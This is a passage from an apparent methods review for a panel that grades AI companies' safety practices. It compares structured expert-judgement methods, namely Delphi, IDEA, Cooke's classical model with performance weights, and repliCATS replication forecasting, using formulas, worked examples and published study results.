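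They may not hold, because the students had much the same general knowledge and little to tell one another. Graefe and Armstrong expected structured methods to help more when members know different things, and to outperform meetings more clearly when some members outrank others. The experiment tested neither condition, but both apply to some extent to the Index. Its reviewers read the same sheets, but a machine-learning professor and a governance researcher will notice different things in them, and a junior reviewer in a meeting might well defer to a famous professor.

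The effect of discussion also varied widely between questions. On the motor vehicle question, it brought nominal groups almost nine points closer to the truth than the average of their own first estimates, but on a question about households with computers it took them five points further away. An organiser who doesn't know the answers can't tell whether discussion has made the estimates better or worse.

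Participants nevertheless preferred talking, and rated nominal groups best on seven of eight measures, including cooperation and satisfaction. Delphi groups reported the most disagreement but also the most confidence in the group's answers, while people in ordinary meetings were the least confident. Satisfaction matters to an institute that needs busy experts to return every six months, although it is not evidence of accuracy.

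Prediction markets did no better than Delphi in the laboratory, and the thesis *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* reports a field experiment on long-term forecasts in which the two did equally well.

All these experiments were small. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, calculated that a sound comparison of just two sizes of Delphi group, five and nine members, would take 60 groups of each size, or 840 people in total. Graefe and Armstrong had 11 groups per method, more than many earlier researchers had. When a study of that size finds no significant difference between methods, one may still be better than another.

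### The IDEA trials

*Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) describes how IDEA's developers tested it in the geopolitical forecasting tournament by eliciting the probabilities of future events. This is closer to real work than answering almanac questions.

Researchers often judge such forecasts by the Brier score, which Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, define for an event with two possible outcomes as follows:

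Brier score = (p₁ − x₁)² + (p₂ − x₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the forecaster gave to the two outcomes, and x is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the other. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 60% to an event that then happens scores 0.4² + 0.4², or 0.32. If discussion persuades them to raise the forecast to 80%, they score 0.08. If the event had not happened, the same change would have raised their score from 0.72 to 1.28, so a discussion that only makes people more confident can worsen their scores.

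In the tournament, IDEA performed well against an equally weighted average and a prediction market. The researchers credited the discussion with clearing up ambiguous wording and letting people share what they knew. Some results were not statistically significant, and the researchers acknowledged that the study may have been too small to detect important effects.

The second trial, reported in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), was about the Great Barrier Reef. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people with varying knowledge of the reef to eight groups. Participants worked remotely and used IDEA's four-step questions to estimate 14 future physical and biological outcomes. Once the outcomes were known, the researchers scored the estimates for accuracy, statistical calibration and informativeness, which is higher for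 narrower intervals. The groups' pooled estimates almost always did better than individual estimates, and the second round improved both.

Fourteen outcomes can expose gross overconfidence, but they are too few to rank people who are moderately good at setting intervals. A perfectly calibrated person's 80% intervals should contain the truth about 11 times out of 14. By chance alone, they would contain it nine times or fewer in about one test in eight, even if the outcomes were independent, and outcomes on a single reef may well not be.

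It is also hard to say whether the second-round gains came from seeing other people's answers, from the discussion or from the extra time to think. RAND's students gained nothing from thinking again, but they had to work from memory. IDEA participants can go back to the evidence. To separate these influences, researchers would need some groups that do more research without discussion and others that see the graph of answers without talking.

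Clearing up ambiguity is the benefit a grading panel could most easily reproduce, for example by deciding whether a review by a laboratory the company hired counts as external.

There is less evidence for IDEA's question format. Dalkey asked two groups for low, middle and high estimates instead of a single figure. In the second group, feedback improved ten medians and worsened only one. This was the best record in the series, but the experiment had no control group. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, still consider it a sensible but insufficiently tested idea that upper and lower bounds improve people's best estimates of one-off events. They also know of no well-powered experiment that compares IDEA with Cooke's method or with SHELF, a protocol in which experts discuss their estimates and try to agree on one. An organisation that chooses IDEA over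 these alternatives is therefore doing so mainly for cost and convenience.

### Conformity and its defence

In a 1974 critique for RAND, Sackman argued that Delphi produces agreement by group suggestion. He also assessed the method against professional standards for opinion questionnaires and for experiments on human subjects. By those standards, he judged conventional Delphi "unreliable and scientifically unvalidated", with possible value only as an informal exercise.

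Dalkey's data partly support the charge of suggestion. How far students moved between rounds depended much more on their distance from the group's median than on their distance from the true answer. Dalkey called these influences the "pull of the median" and the pull of the truth. He concluded that the groups had converged too much, because accuracy had not improved in line with agreement. The same spread of answers went with a larger error in the second round than in the first.

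Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, reviewed research in social psychology and concluded that a pull towards consensus remains in Delphi even though panellists are anonymous, partly because people take others' agreement as evidence. They also warned that a panellist's confidence may signal status rather than expertise. In a multiple-choice experiment described in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, participants were substantially influenced by the group's answers even though they saw only a summary of them.

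Conformity can improve a group's answer if the less accurate members are the ones who conform. Dalkey classed the students as holdouts, who kept their first answer to a question, or swingers, who changed it. The holdouts' first answers tended to be more accurate. Suppose the true answer is 100, four holdouts average 110 and four swingers average 170. The group's mean is 140. If the swingers move halfway towards that mean, they average 155 and the group's mean falls to 132.5, which is closer to the true answer even though nobody has learned a new fact about the question.

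The argument holds only if people who know more are also less willing to change their estimates. If the holdouts are wrong, with estimates of 170 against the swingers' 110, the same movement raises the mean from 140 to 147.5.

The number of cases in which the whole group was more accurate than its holdouts rose from 94 to 125 after the second round. If all the improvement had come from swingers drifting towards the mean, groups whose holdouts had been more accurate than the whole group would have stayed that way. Dalkey took this as a sign that feedback also prompts people to use knowledge they had not drawn on the first time. Changes in the median also suggest this, because in a group with an odd number of members, the median can change only if someone crosses it, not if everyone just moves closer to it.

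This is a reasonable answer to the charge that feedback works only through suggestion. Rowe and Wright's count supports it, because groups that only conformed would be unlikely to beat plain averages in 12 of 16 studies. But this evidence does not answer Sackman's complaint that organisers were selling the method before anyone had properly tested it, or show how much of the agreement in any particular study is mere conformity.

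Bolger and colleagues later tested the majority's influence more directly. They recruited 252 people online and asked them ten yes-or-no questions about events in the near future. After each answer, participants saw between 6 and 18 answers from an earlier group, with reasons. The researchers arranged these so that two-thirds always contradicted the participant's own answer.

Only about one in ten answers changed, whereas most would have if people had simply followed the majority. Changes for the better and worse roughly cancelled out, so the procedure did not improve accuracy overall. This counts less against Delphi than it might seem, because the majority in this experiment was right only when the participant was wrong. In a real panel the majority is often right, which gives people some reason to follow it.

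The result gives some support to Dalkey's idea about holdouts. Most first answers were correct and the changes cancelled out, so people who were wrong must have switched at a higher rate than people who were right. For example, if 65 of every 100 first answers were right and five switched in each direction, about 8% of the right answers would have changed, compared with 14% of the wrong ones. People who were right may have been more confident, or the arguments for the correct answer may have been better.

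Neither explanation lets an organiser identify the experts by their manner. In Bolger and colleagues' experiment, initial confidence did not predict who would change an answer. In the RAND experiments, students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable were never more accurate as a subgroup than the whole group. But when a group's average self-rating on a question was high, its median answer tended to be closer to the truth. A grading panel could therefore ask reviewers how well they know each domain and use a low average to flag grades that may be unreliable, but it should not use these ratings to decide whose grades to keep.

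Bolger and colleagues were surprised by how few people changed their answers, because in practice panellists often revise a lot between Delphi rounds. They suggested that the yes-or-no format might be the reason, since it doesn't allow small concessions. Letter grades with pluses and minuses do, so a reviewer who would never change a yes to a no may readily change a C to a C+.

### Judgements with no answer to look up

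Most of these experiments used students rather than experts, and asked questions with numerical or yes-or-no answers. The first limitation is probably less serious, since IDEA's reef participants included people who knew the subject well, and they too improved between rounds. When a grade has no known answer, however, nobody can compare the holdouts' accuracy with the swingers', and the defence against the conformity objection rests mainly on that comparison. In the invented panel of seven reviewers, Cedar and Fir may have kept their first grades because they knew the most about the company, or because those grades were already near the middle, where there was little pressure to move. RAND's holdouts also clustered near the median.

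Dalkey thought a panel might still treat some value judgements as estimates of a "correct" answer, and proposed three tests of this assumption. The individual answers should form a sensible distribution instead of being scattered evenly or split between the extremes. They should converge after feedback. Two similar groups should reach similar answers and move in the same direction when they see their own results.

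Convergence is the weakest of these checks, because panelists who merely conform to one another would pass it. Comparing two groups is a check much harder to pass by conformity alone, provided that neither group sees the other's answers. If one panel moved from a C to a B after discussion and a second panel moved from a C to a D on the same evidence, the difference would have come from the panelists rather than the evidence.

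## Cooke's classical model and its record in past studies

In the Delphi experiments, people's confidence and self-rated knowledge were little help in deciding whose answers to trust. Cooke's classical model instead weights experts by how well they do on calibration questions, which are test questions from their own field that they answer alongside the questions the organisers want answered.

A good calibration question is one experts can reason about but can't look up. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, imagine a panel that meets in November 2019 to estimate what share of European children will be unvaccinated in 2030. For calibration, the organisers could ask about the shares in 2015 to 2018 if the only report with those figures is due in December. For AI companies, a comparable question might be how soon a company will publish a promised report.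 If nothing suitable is about to be published, organisers use unpublished past data or figures from a neighbouring subject. General-knowledge questions like RAND's about African telephones would not be suitable. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, cite research showing that performance on almanac questions does not predict performance in an expert's own field.

### From percentiles to a calibration score

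Experts answer every question with three numbers, which are their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the true value. The expert believes there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the 5th percentile, an equal chance that it is above or below the 50th percentile (the median), and a 5% chance that it is above the 95th percentile.

These numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should, over many questions, fall into the intervals in these shares:

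p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

When the true answers are in, the analyst counts how many fell into each interval and divides by the number of questions, N, to get the observed shares, s. The relative information measures how far the observed shares are from the expected ones:

I(s,p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

This is zero when the two sets of shares are equal and grows as they diverge. An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. For a well-calibrated expert whose errors on different questions are independent, 2N·I(s,p) roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which statisticians use to judge how far counts stray from expected shares by chance. The calibration score is the probability that such a variable is at least as large as the value observed:

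calibration score = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N·I(s,p))

A score of 0.01 means that a well-calibrated expert would do this badly only one time in a hundred. The model is called "classical" because in this step the analyst treats each expert as a hypothesis in classical statistics and tests how well the data support it. Many later papers call the score "statistical accuracy".

Suppose two invented experts, Maple and Willow, each answer ten calibration questions. For Maple, one true answer is below the 5th percentile, four are between the 5th and the median, four are between the median and the 95th, and one is above the 95th. The observed shares are (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1), so

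I = 2 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.1386 − 0.0942 = 0.0444

Multiplying by 2N, or 20, gives 0.89. A chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 0.89 about 83% of the time, so Maple's calibration score is 0.83.

Willow's counts are 4, 1, 2 and 3. Seven of the ten true answers lie outside ranges that should have missed only one. The sum is now

I = 0.8318 − 0.1504 − 0.1622 + 0.5375 = 1.0567

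This gives a statistic of 21.1 and a calibration score of about 0.0001.

The table shows how quickly the score falls as more of an expert's ranges miss the truth.

| Ranges that miss | Counts in the four intervals | 2N·I(s,p) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 2 (Maple) | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 3.6 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 3, 3, 3, 1 | 7.3 | 0.06 |
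| 5 | 3, 2, 3, 2 | 10.6 | 0.01 |
| 7 (Willow) | 4, 1, 2, 3 | 21.1 | 0.0001 |

An expert whose ranges always contain the true answer scores lower than Maple, because those ranges are probably too wide. Maple's 0.83 is the highest score possible with ten questions, since a perfect score of 1 would require half an answer in each tail. A perfect score is possible only with at least 20 questions.

With so few questions, small differences between scores mean little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who give identical ranges for ten questions and identical medians for six of them. On the other four, one expert's median is exactly right. The more accurate expert scores 0.39 and the other 0.83, because the model counts a true answer that equals the median as falling in the interval below it. Hanea and Nane also show that the chi-square approximation is poor for ten questions. They advise treating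 any score above about 0.05 as good, and using at least 15 calibration questions in a workshop of a day or more. But the weights are proportional to the exact scores, so small differences that an analyst should ignore still affect the result.

### Information, cutoff and weight

Calibration alone would reward caution too much, because experts can protect themselves with very wide ranges. The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with one spread evenly over the whole range of plausible values. The analyst takes the smallest range that covers every expert's answers and the true value, if known, and usually adds 10% at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of this range that an expert's four intervals occupy, the score for that question is

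information = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

The expert's overall information score is the average over all questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 give a score of 0.55. Halving the range, to 40, 50 and 60, roughly doubles the score to 1.1. But percentiles of 15, 17 and 75 give about 1.15, despite covering a range three times as wide, because the expert has put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. The true answer has no direct effect on this score, so an expert can score high by concentrating probability on the wrong values.

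Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, provided that the calibration score reaches a cutoff:

weight ∝ calibration score × information score, or 0 below the cutoff

Suppose Maple has an information score of 0.55 and Willow, whose ranges are half as wide, has 1.1. Multiplying each information score by the matching calibration score gives about 0.46 for Maple and 0.0001 for Willow. Under equal weighting, each would count for half. Under performance weighting, Maple gets more than 99.9% of the weight and Willow about 0.02%, and any cutoff above 0.0001 would cut Willow's weight to zero. Willow's narrower ranges hardly affect the result because Maple's calibration score is about 8,000 times as high.

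Information matters more when two experts are about equally well calibrated. Suppose a third expert, Alder, has three misses, a calibration score of 0.31 and an information score of 1.1. The product of Alder's two scores is about 0.34, so Maple would get 57% of the weight and Alder 43%. Maple would get 73% if they were equally informative.

The analyst uses software to find the cutoff by trial. The software raises the cutoff from one expert's calibration score to the next, dropping the experts who fall below it. It scores each resulting combination on the calibration questions as it would an expert, and keeps the combination with the highest product of calibration and information. This can exclude many experts. In 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, one expert received all the weight.

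Cooke (2016), in *Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment*, explains that on real data, the weights that give the combination the best score generally do not reflect how well the individual experts did. Cooke also explains that experts should have no reason to shade their answers to gain influence. With the cutoff, the combined score is a "proper" scoring rule in the long run, meaning that experts maximise their expected weight by stating what they believe.

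Cooke also says that experts with zero weight are not rejected, because a smaller group has already captured their input. Their answers still help set the range used for the information scores. This defence makes sense for a statistical procedure, but it would be harder to explain to a panel of seven AI safety reviewers that one of them had decided all the grades.

### Averaging distributions rather than limits

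To combine the answers, the analyst turns each expert's three percentiles into a full distribution, usually by spreading the probability evenly within each interval. The combined distribution for a question is the weighted average of these curves:

f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₑfₑ(x)

Here the weights add up to 1 and e is the number of experts. In a common variant called item weights, the analyst uses each expert's information score for the individual question instead of their average score across all questions. Experts can then lower their own weight on a question they know little about by giving a wider range.

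IDEA usually averages the limits of experts' ranges, which can give a very different result from averaging their distributions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give the example of one expert whose 90% range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the limits gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range, though both experts consider it very unlikely to contain the truth. Averaging the distributions preserves the disagreement, because the combined distribution extends from about 0 to 11.

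Averaging experts' medians can give a very different estimate from averaging their distributions and taking the median of the result. In an elicitation at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true figure was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was quite close to 200, with or without performance weights.

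### The Delft database

Cooke developed the model at Delft University of Technology, and its past applications form an unusually large public record of expert judgement. The original database covers 45 panels with 521 experts, who gave about 67,000 probability distributions on subjects such as nuclear accidents, volcanoes, chemical plants and bovine disease. Clients paid for these studies to help with real decisions. Most of the quantities the clients wanted can't be observed, or can't be observed in time, so researchers have used the calibration questions to compare ways of combining experts.

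Cooke and Goossens compared performance weighting, equal weighting and the single best expert on the product of calibration and information. Performance weighting scored strictly higher than both alternatives in 27 panels and coincided with the best expert in 15. The best expert scored highest in two panels and equal weighting in one. Weighting cannot make up for a lack of good experts. In a study of how radioactive material moves through soil, all four experts and every combination of them had very poor calibration scores, about 0.0001.

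Individual experts are often poorly calibrated. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of the 322 experts in the database had calibration scores below 0.05. Combining experts' judgments helps a great deal, as only about 7% of combinations scored that low across 74 studies and three ways of weighting. The choice of weights affected calibration less than combining did. In the 63 studies with at least ten calibration questions, performance weights were clearly better calibrated in 51%, equal weights were clearly better in 8%, and Hanea and Nane could not meaningfully distinguish the two in 41%. The two differed more in information, with performance weights scoring higher in the vast majority of studies.

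Studies conducted after 2006 had more resources and better documentation than earlier ones. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, analysed 33 of them, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in all but one study, and in a typical study the combined score for performance weights was 3.4 times as high. The exception was a study of grants to enrol children in health insurance in Nebraska, where the procedure gave all the weight to one of four experts, whose calibration score was only 0.03.

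These results are in-sample, meaning the analysts scored the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. This favours performance weights, especially because the analyst chooses the cutoff that maximises the score used in the comparison. When Colson and Cooke left out this optimisation, equal weights were better calibrated in 30% of the studies.

### Clemen's challenge and leave-one-out tests

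In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether the weighting scheme encourages experts to report their beliefs honestly on each question, and how well performance weights do on questions not used to set them.

The table of scores shows that an expert can sometimes gain by answering dishonestly. An expert who is sure that all ten ranges contain the truth can expect a calibration score of about 0.55. Giving a deliberately absurd range on one question could raise the expected score to 0.68, and doing so on two could raise it to 0.83. The scheme does encourage honesty over a long series of questions, but ten is too few for that, though few experts will be sure enough of their ranges to try this.

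Scoring each question separately and adding up the scores has a different drawback. Colson and Cooke describe an expert who puts the chance of heads at 50% for every toss of a coin of unknown composition. This forecast gets the same score for heads as for tails, so the total is the same whether 100 tosses produce 50 heads or 100. The classical model avoids this by comparing the expected and observed shares of outcomes across all the questions.

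To test performance on unseen questions, Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, reset the weights using the others and used the new combination to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five. Lin and Cheng extended the test to more of the Delft studies. Performance weights were significantly better in their first analysis, which covered 28 studies. Their second analysis, *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (2009), covered 40 studies and found no clear advantage over equal weights. Both ways of combining experts did significantly better than relying on the best expert. Lin and Cheng concluded that calibration questions might still be useful for finding better experts, but doubted whether they were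 worth the extra effort.

Cooke objects that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert always gives an 80% chance of heads and the other 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have done equally well and get equal weight, so the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tail and resets the weights in proportion to the probability each expert gave the remaining results, the expert who favoured heads gets four times the weight of the other. The combined forecast then gives the missing tail a chance of only 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%. The same happens when a head is left out, so the forecast always gives the missing result 32% instead of 50%. Over ten tosses, the likelihood falls to about 1% of what it would have been with equal weights.

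The bias is real, though this example exaggerates it by making the experts exactly equal. Removing one question also distorts the weights in actual studies, since it can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more. Colson and Cooke add that Lin and Cheng did not report checking their code against the standard software, and that some of their figures differ widely from the published ones. Lin and Cheng's null result is therefore weak evidence that performance weights don't work. But anyone who wants a panel to do the extra work of performance weighting has to show that it helps.

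### Training questions and test questions

Colson and Cooke used larger test sets. They divided each study's calibration questions into a training set for determining the weights and a test set for comparing performance weights with equal weights. A small training set makes the weights unstable, while a small test set makes it hard to tell which combination is better. They chose training sets with 80% of the questions. A study with ten questions has 45 possible training sets of eight, each leaving two questions for the test. Colson and Cooke calculated the scores for every split, averaged them, and divided the average combined score for performance weights by the average for equal weights.

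Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand. But the typical ratio of the performance-weight score to the equal-weight score fell from 3.4 to 1.44. Across studies, the ratio ranged from 7.5, for errors by flight crews, to 0.44, for surgical procedures. In the surgical study, performance weights had scored comfortably higher in-sample, so a good in-sample result doesn't guarantee a good result on other questions.

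The advantage came from precision. On the test questions, the performance-weighted combinations had about three-quarters of the calibration score of the equal-weight combinations but twice the information. Multiplying these gives 1.5, close to the typical ratio. Colson and Cooke argue that the loss of calibration is minor, because calibration scores commonly differ by a factor of 10,000 within a single panel. That is a fair point about experts like Willow, but the result still depends on multiplying the two scores, which makes a doubling of information outweigh the loss of a quarter of the calibration score. A decision-maker who mainly fears being surprised might prefer the wider equal-weight ranges.

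Eggstaff and colleagues had earlier tested every possible split in 62 studies. Colson and Cooke report that the performance-weighted median was also closer to the truth than the equal-weighted one in 74% of the 75 million test predictions. These predictions reuse the same answers in different splits, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be. But the classical model does not reward closeness to the truth, so this result is harder to dismiss as a product of the scoring.

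Cooke and colleagues later extended the database to 49 studies conducted after 2006, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Using the same 80% training sets, performance weights outperformed equal weights in 42 of the studies, and the typical ratio rose to 1.63. The 49 studies include the original 33, so this result is only partly independent of the earlier one. But if the results for those 33 did not change, performance weights did better in all 16 added studies. Average calibration scores on the test questions were 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.5, so both combinations were well calibrated.

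Cooke and colleagues also measured how close the best estimates came to the truth. Averaging the experts' medians typically produced an error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted distribution's median and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted distribution's median. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and averaging the distributions, which requires no calibration questions. The further gain from performance weights was about 13%. These figures appear to be in-sample.

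Performance weighting helped most when the panel had a very well-calibrated expert. In the larger dataset, the typical ratio was 2.1 when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, but only 1.2 when it was lower. The number of experts and the number of calibration questions mattered less.

A particular expert's weight may be unstable even where the method works on average. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, which allow 560 training sets of 13. Eight experts received weight on at least one of these sets, and seven of those eight had a weight of zero on some sets and 100% on others. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that cross-validation supports the weighting method but not any specific combination. If a grading panel used weights like these, a company with a poor grade could reasonably ask what grade it would have received with three different calibration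 questions.

### Whether good experts stay good

According to Hanea, McBride and colleagues in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, opponents of performance weighting argue that stable differences between experts are too difficult to measure. Two of these opponents, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, evaluated Cooke's model, and Cooke (2015) replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* that they had ignored extensive public data on how experts perform. Bolger and Rowe (2015) answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* that only experiments could determine whether unequal weights are useful.

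Bolger and Rowe have a point, because cross-validation only shows that weights based on some calibration questions work for other calibration questions. The organisers chose both sets, perhaps from the same report. Clients care about the target questions, whose answers rarely become known. An experimenter could give a panel target questions with known answers, set the weights without looking at those answers, and then see which way of combining the experts' judgments did best.

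A Dutch study of property rents came close to such a test. Three portfolio managers and two risk analysts estimated 16 office-rent indices, which served as calibration questions, and the rents of properties that an investment firm managed. Performance weighting gave all the weight to one portfolio manager, whose calibration score was 0.33, compared with 0.06 for equal weights, but the equally weighted medians were slightly closer to the true indices. A year later, the researchers retrieved 15 of the actual rents. Over all 31 quantities, performance weights had a calibration score of 0.82 and equal weights 0.005. But these performance weights were based on all 31 answers, so the 0.82 is not an out-of-sample score. The original weights were also sensitive to individual questions. For eight of the 16 calibration questions, removing that question alone changed the combined distribution about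 as much as the experts differed among themselves.

Cooke and colleagues tried to answer the objection about stable differences by shuffling answers between experts. In a panel of 15, for example, they took the 15 answers to each question and dealt them out at random to 15 imaginary experts. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies. If some experts had scored higher only by luck, two or three real panels should have had an average calibration score above the 95th percentile of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. They estimate that luck could still account for the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

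The shuffling test is strong evidence that experts who do badly on some questions tend to do badly on others in the same session. It is weaker evidence of lasting skill, because someone who was tired throughout the session would also do badly on many questions. It also doesn't show that skill at giving percentiles carries over to other kinds of judgement. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that it does, and cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles tended to be worse at judging how strongly quantities depend on one another. Choosing a letter grade for a company's governance differs from giving percentiles at least as much as judging dependence does.

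Colson and Cooke find further support in the forecasting tournament in which researchers also tested IDEA. The winning team, led by Philip Tetlock, picked a small group of "superforecasters" from more than 3,000 people based on their performance, in effect giving zero weight to about 98% of them. But an organiser with only seven reviewers can drop few of them and will find it harder to tell skill from luck.

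### Performance weights for IDEA groups

Organisers can combine discussion with performance weights. In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) applied the classical model to the IDEA trial on the Great Barrier Reef, using the second-round answers that 58 people in eight groups gave to 13 questions. They rescaled each person's range to a 90% interval, treating its limits as the 5th and 95th percentiles and the best estimate as the median. Only 23 of the 58 participants had a calibration score above 0.05.

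The table gives the median results for the eight groups. The performance weights are the optimised version, with item weights.

| How the analysts combined each group's answers | Calibration score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the limits, as IDEA usually does | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Equal weights on distributions | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Performance weights on distributions | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Performance weights thus gave narrower distributions without reducing the median calibration score, but switching from averaged limits to averaged distributions changed the combined score more. That difference may partly come from how the analysts handled zeros. The true answer to two questions was zero, but the model assumes continuous quantities and did not allow zero as an expert's lower limit. The analysts replaced those zeros with tiny positive numbers, which put the true answers just outside the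 ranges. After they corrected for this, averaging the limits still produced overconfident ranges, but less so.

In some groups, the best estimate from the optimised performance-weighted combination was less accurate than that of the middle-ranking individual. This can happen because the classical model rewards good distributions and largely ignores how close the median is to the truth. Hemming and colleagues describe an extreme case in which someone whose median is exactly right on nine of ten questions could fail the calibration test. With counts of 1, 9, 0 and 0, the score would be about 0.003.

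Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weights can improve a group's judgement but that nobody can guarantee this in advance. Their comparison is in-sample, so it probably overstates the benefit of performance weights. Cooke and Goossens likewise say that no theorem shows performance weights to be better than equal ones, and that the case for them is based on experience.

The method also takes more work. Hemming and colleagues found it difficult to write questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef that could be answered within three to six months, even though scientists monitor the reef closely. Colson and Cooke suggest that organisers who do collect such questions run the cross-validation as part of each study. If performance weights do better than equal weights in-sample but worse on the test questions, the organisers might choose equal weights. Hemming and colleagues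 also think the main benefit of calibration questions is showing which combination best represents the panel's uncertainty, even if that is the equally weighted one.

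## Structured panels that judged research papers

Reading an 85-page dossier and grading a company is much more like judging published research than like estimating office rents or counting starfish. Panels that judge research read a document whose authors want it to look good, weigh the methods, and decide how far to trust the result. Other researchers then repeat some of the studies, so the organisers can check the panel's judgements against the outcomes. Safety grades never get that check, so these panels are probably the best evidence on whether structured discussion improves judgements of written material.

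These panels usually predict whether a claim will replicate, meaning that a new study will find a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Replicability is narrower than quality, because a study that measures the wrong thing can still replicate.

### The repliCATS trial

The repliCATS project at the University of Melbourne uses the IDEA steps to forecast whether research claims will replicate. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes its validation study, held at a workshop in Rotterdam in 2019. The 25 participants, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology, worked in five groups of five. Every group assessed the same 25 claims from the social and behavioural sciences, all of which other researchers had already tried to replicate.

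Participants had about 15 minutes per claim to read a summary and the paper, estimate the probability that the claim would replicate, and write down their reasons. A facilitator who didn't know the outcomes then led a discussion of about 15 minutes, and participants gave a second estimate.

The average estimate was on the right side of 50% for 21 of the 25 claims, or 84%. With so few claims, the method's long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 94%. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* (Fraser, Bush and colleagues, 2023) also reports an "area under the curve" of 0.94. For a random pair of claims, one that replicated and one that didn't, there was a 94% chance that the panel had given the one that replicated a higher probability. Always guessing the more common outcome would score 0.5, so the panel could clearly tell the two kinds of claim apart.

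The IDEA groups may have been helped by the fact that the replication results were already public and that most participants were psychologists judging psychology. The organisers excluded ten claims that had been in the news, but 22 of the participants' roughly 1,900 written comments still suggested that they knew an outcome. Prediction markets had been right 71% to 86% of the time in the projects that supplied the claims, so the trial is not evidence that IDEA groups forecast better than markets.

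### What the discussion added

Wintle and colleagues compared the two rounds by Brier score. Their version counts only one of the two outcomes, so scores are half those given by the earlier formula, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Participants' average scores ranged from 0.127 to 0.251 in the first round and from 0.123 to 0.236 in the second. The overall average fell by 0.03, and 20 of the 25 participants improved.

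Convergence may explain some of that improvement. Suppose two people give a claim a 40% and an 80% chance of replicating, and it replicates. Their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20. If both move to 60%, each scores 0.16. Their average score improves by 0.04, even though the group's average forecast is still 60%.

But convergence alone can't explain these results. Of the 625 pairs of estimates, 254 moved towards the right answer, by an average of 13 percentage points, 121 moved away from it, by an average of 11 points, and 250 didn't change. The net movement was about 3 points towards the right answer. If people had only converged on their group's average, it would have been zero. The group forecasts therefore improved too, though a shift of 3 points will seldom move a forecast from one side of 50% to the other.

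According to Wintle and colleagues, the discussions most often helped by correcting or clarifying what the claim was. One participant lowered their estimate from 70% to 50% after learning that the sample size didn't match the reported statistics. Others deferred to group members who seemed to know more.

The written reasons also show participants drawing opposite conclusions from the same fact. Some took a large effect as a sign that a claim would replicate, while others thought the effect was too large to be true. Some AI Safety Index reviewers similarly disagreed about what an absence of reported retaliation meant, but they had no opportunity to discover that they disagreed.

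### Who judged well

Before the workshop, participants took a 22-question quiz on statistics and on research about replication. Higher scores went with better forecasts, but only weakly in the first round, where the correlation was 0.34 and not statistically significant. In the second round it was 0.46. Each extra correct answer went with a Brier score about 0.006 lower, so the difference for five more correct answers was about as large as the improvement from the second round. The statistics questions accounted for most of this relationship between quiz scores and accuracy.

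Education and publications did not predict accuracy. People with experience of preregistration (publishing a study's plan before collecting the data) were more accurate. So were people who gave more distinct kinds of reasons, but this breadth of reasoning explained only about 17% of the variation in accuracy in the first round and 15% in the second round.

The repliCATS participants who changed their estimates most were the most accurate in the second round, whereas in Dalkey's RAND experiments those who changed least tended to be more accurate. The repliCATS participants could learn more from one another because they could point to passages in the paper, while Dalkey's students saw little more than numbers.

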